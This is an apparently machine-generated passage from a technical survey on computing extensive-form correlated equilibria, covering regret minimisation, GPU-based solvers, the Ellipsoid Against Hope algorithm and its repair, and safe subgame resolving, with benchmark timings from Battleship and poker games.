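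For a fixed λ, the penalised problem is a single zero-sum game. A chance move determines whether a player may deviate and which one, and only that player learns the result. Since the mediator doesn't know whether anyone is deviating, it must use one strategy that both serves the objective and deters every player from deviating. With standard regret minimisation, the distance from an optimal equilibrium after T iterations falls in proportion to T^(−1/4). A faster version that predicts the opponent's next move improves this to T^(−1/2).

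A large multiplier also magnifies errors, so the zero-sum game has to be solved more precisely. The paper therefore gives a second method, which sets a target τ for the objective. An imaginary opponent divides a total weight of 1 between the shortfall from τ and the players' gains from deviating. If the mediator can keep the weighted sum at zero or below, some equilibrium reaches the target. Binary search then finds the highest such τ. This requires solving several games instead of one, but their payoffs stay within fixed bounds.

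Zhang and colleagues compared the first method, regret minimisation, with linear programming on 23 games, with a time limit of one hour and an accuracy of 1 percent of the payoff range. For the best EFCE in a Battleship game with 254,239 nodes, linear programming took 3 minutes 40 seconds and regret minimisation took 45 seconds. With 1.4 million nodes, only regret minimisation finished, in just under 11 minutes. On a version of Leduc poker with 12,688 nodes, linear programming took more than 21 minutes and regret minimisation took 7 seconds. Linear programming was slightly faster for the certification equilibrium of the smaller Battleship game, at 37 seconds against 40. The comparison somewhat favours regret minimisation, because the paper reports that method's fastest time over several settings and 1 percent is a modest accuracy.

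When a game tree is too large to traverse in full, a neural network can search for deviations instead. Zhang and colleagues combined this approach with the target method to design a four-round auction. Their rule raised about 1.1 in revenue, whereas no second-price auction raised more than 1. But a network may miss the best deviation, so its failure to find a profitable one does not prove that none exists. A feasible solution of the dual system would prove it.

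### Timings on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once. This suits methods that multiply by sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, better than methods that factorise them. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, on which the solver PDLP is based. For a program in the form "minimise cᵀz subject to Mz = q, z ≥ 0", with multipliers w for the equations, one step is

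- z′ = max(0, z − η(c − Mᵀw)), entry by entry
- w′ = w + θ(q − M(2z′ − z)),

where η and θ are step sizes. The expression 2z′ − z extends the latest change in z a little further. Without it, z and w can spiral away from the solution.

Here z can contain the strategy and the continuation values of the full dual system, so the method combines that system with the computationally light steps of regret minimisation. It stores M but not its factors, and needs no special algorithm for projecting onto X. The gains over older solvers vary with the problem. For planning which power plants to run, *Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026) reports a potential speed-up of about three times over simplex and barrier methods.

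Regret minimisation has gained more from GPUs. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as a series of sparse matrix operations, one for each level of the players' decision trees. On a GPU, their program ran up to 3,413 times as fast as the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a popular library for games. OpenSpiel is a weak baseline, however, because its CFR code is written for readability over speed. On Leduc poker, a faster CPU program took 1.2 milliseconds per round, while Kim and Sandholm's took 12.9.

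Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, improved the method further by working out the whole sequence of operations once, before the first round. Only the numbers change after that, so the GPU can repeat a recorded sequence without waiting for new instructions. Their program needed 0.38 milliseconds per round on a zero-sum Battleship game with about 210,000 positions. It reached an exploitability of 0.007 in 0.47 seconds, compared with 14.9 seconds for Kim and Sandholm's program on the same type of GPU. Li and Huang's program took only 3.8 seconds even on eight CPU threads, which means much of the improvement comes from how they arrange the data. Kim and Sandholm's program was slightly faster, though, on a poker endgame with 36 million positions, almost all of them leaves.

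These timings are for Nash equilibria of zero-sum games, where flow equations describe both players' plans, and do not carry over directly to the EFCE. The filling order for Ξ also consists of divisions and sums, which suggests that a similar approach could work, but ξ can have far more entries than a player has sequences.

### Finding one equilibrium without optimising

A mediator who will accept any equilibrium can use a method that never describes Ξ. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden developed it for ordinary correlated equilibria of one-shot games with many players. Such an equilibrium is a lottery x over combinations of actions with Ux ≥ 0, where each row of U compares one recommended action with one alternative. The vector x has exponentially many entries, but U has few rows. Consider the program

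maximise the sum of all x_s subject to Ux ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.

Multiplying an equilibrium by any positive number gives another feasible x, so the objective has no upper limit. By weak duality, the dual constraints

Uᵀw ≤ −1, w ≥ 0

have no solution. The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on them anyway, which is why it is called Ellipsoid Against Hope.

Each proposed w assigns a weight to every possible deviation, and the algorithm finds independent lotteries under which the weighted deviations cancel out. For example, suppose w gives weight 2 to switching from action a to action b, and weight 1 to switching back. If the player chooses a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, the weighted flow is 2/3 in each direction. The deviations then change nothing on average, so their weighted gain is zero. The dual constraints require this gain to be at least 1 under every lottery, so the lotteries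 the algorithm finds give an inequality that w violates.

After polynomially many steps, the ellipsoid is so small that the inequalities collected have no common solution. By duality, some mixture of the corresponding replies is then an equilibrium, and solving a small linear program gives its weights.

Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a flaw in this argument in 2010. An inequality from a randomised reply is an average of the original ones and may need more digits than any of them, so the ellipsoid method can stop too early. They also gave a three-player game in which the algorithm can miss every exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired the method in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2013) by replacing each randomised reply with a combination of pure strategies. They fix one player's strategy at a time, choosing one that keeps the average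 weighted gain from deviating at or below zero. The repaired method finds an exact equilibrium that mixes only polynomially many combinations.

In a sequential game, the number of pure strategies is exponential, so U has too many rows as well. Huang and von Stengel's *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (2008) adapted the method to the EFCE, where the continuation values keep the number of incentive constraints polynomial and only the list of strategy combinations is exponential. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's repair also works for this version. Farina and Pipis later used the same approach for linear correlated equilibria. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), Daskalakis and colleagues have since extended efficient algorithms for these equilibria to strategy sets that a program can access only through queries.

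Huang and von Stengel's algorithm works with any number of players and with chance moves, where finding the best EFCE is NP-hard. The mediator cannot control the payoffs in the equilibrium the algorithm finds. Farina and colleagues note that the algorithm is also limited to very small games in practice. Its theoretical advantage is precision, because the 1/ε² rounds of regret minimisation become impractical when ε is exponentially small, as the tutorial chapter *Ellipsoid Against Hope* points out.

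### Recomputing a plan during play

A mediator can also postpone part of the computation until the game has started. It begins with a blueprint, a simple correlation plan for the whole game. When play enters a subgame, the mediator recomputes its recommendations for that subgame only. A subgame includes everything that can follow any of its positions, and it never contains only part of an information set. Libratus made this technique, called subgame resolving, prominent in poker. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) extended it to the EFCE in two-player games without chance moves.

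Recomputing can destroy incentives that the blueprint provided. A player deciding whether to disobey a recommendation considers what they could earn in the subgames that may follow. If the new plans treat deviators better than the blueprint did, disobeying may become profitable. The player does not yet know which subgame will come, so every plan the mediator might compute affects the decision, even though the mediator will compute only one.

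Ling and Fang solve this problem by bounding the continuation values. Suppose that under the blueprint, obeying at some trigger contributes 4 to a player's expected payoff, while the best deviation contributes 3. They split the difference equally, so the contribution from deviating may rise to at most 3.5 and the contribution from obeying may fall to no less than 3.5.

They then pass these allowances down the tree. Suppose the deviation leads to two information sets in different subgames, each with a continuation value of 1.5, and obedience leads to two information sets worth 2 each. Each deviation value may rise to 1.75, and each obedience value may fall to 1.75. The mediator can then recompute either subgame without looking at the other, and the deviation still cannot become profitable. Where a deviator chooses between moves on the way, each move may use the full allowance, because the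 deviator takes only one. The payoffs from obeying different recommendations add up, so those moves have to share the allowance.

If the blueprint already allows a profitable deviation at a trigger, the limits are the blueprint's values, and the gain from deviating cannot grow. For triggers inside the subgame, the usual dual system applies, with the gain limited to at most what the blueprint allowed. As before, the solver can return continuation values that are larger than necessary without harm.

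The blueprint satisfies all these constraints, so the linear program always has a solution. If its objective is the subgame's contribution to total payoff, the new plan's total payoff is never lower than the blueprint's. Ling and Fang tested this on a Battleship game with six squares and 36 subgames, starting from a blueprint in which both players act at random. Each recomputation took at most ten seconds on a laptop processor, and the players' expected total payoff over all subgames rose by about 0.167. For games whose full correlation plan would not fit in memory, Ling and Fang replace the linear program with regret minimisation, which took less than half a second per round and used at most two gigabytes of memory.

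Dividing the allowances equally is safe but arbitrary. One subgame may need more than its share while another's share goes unused, so the recomputed plans can fall short of the best EFCE for the whole game.
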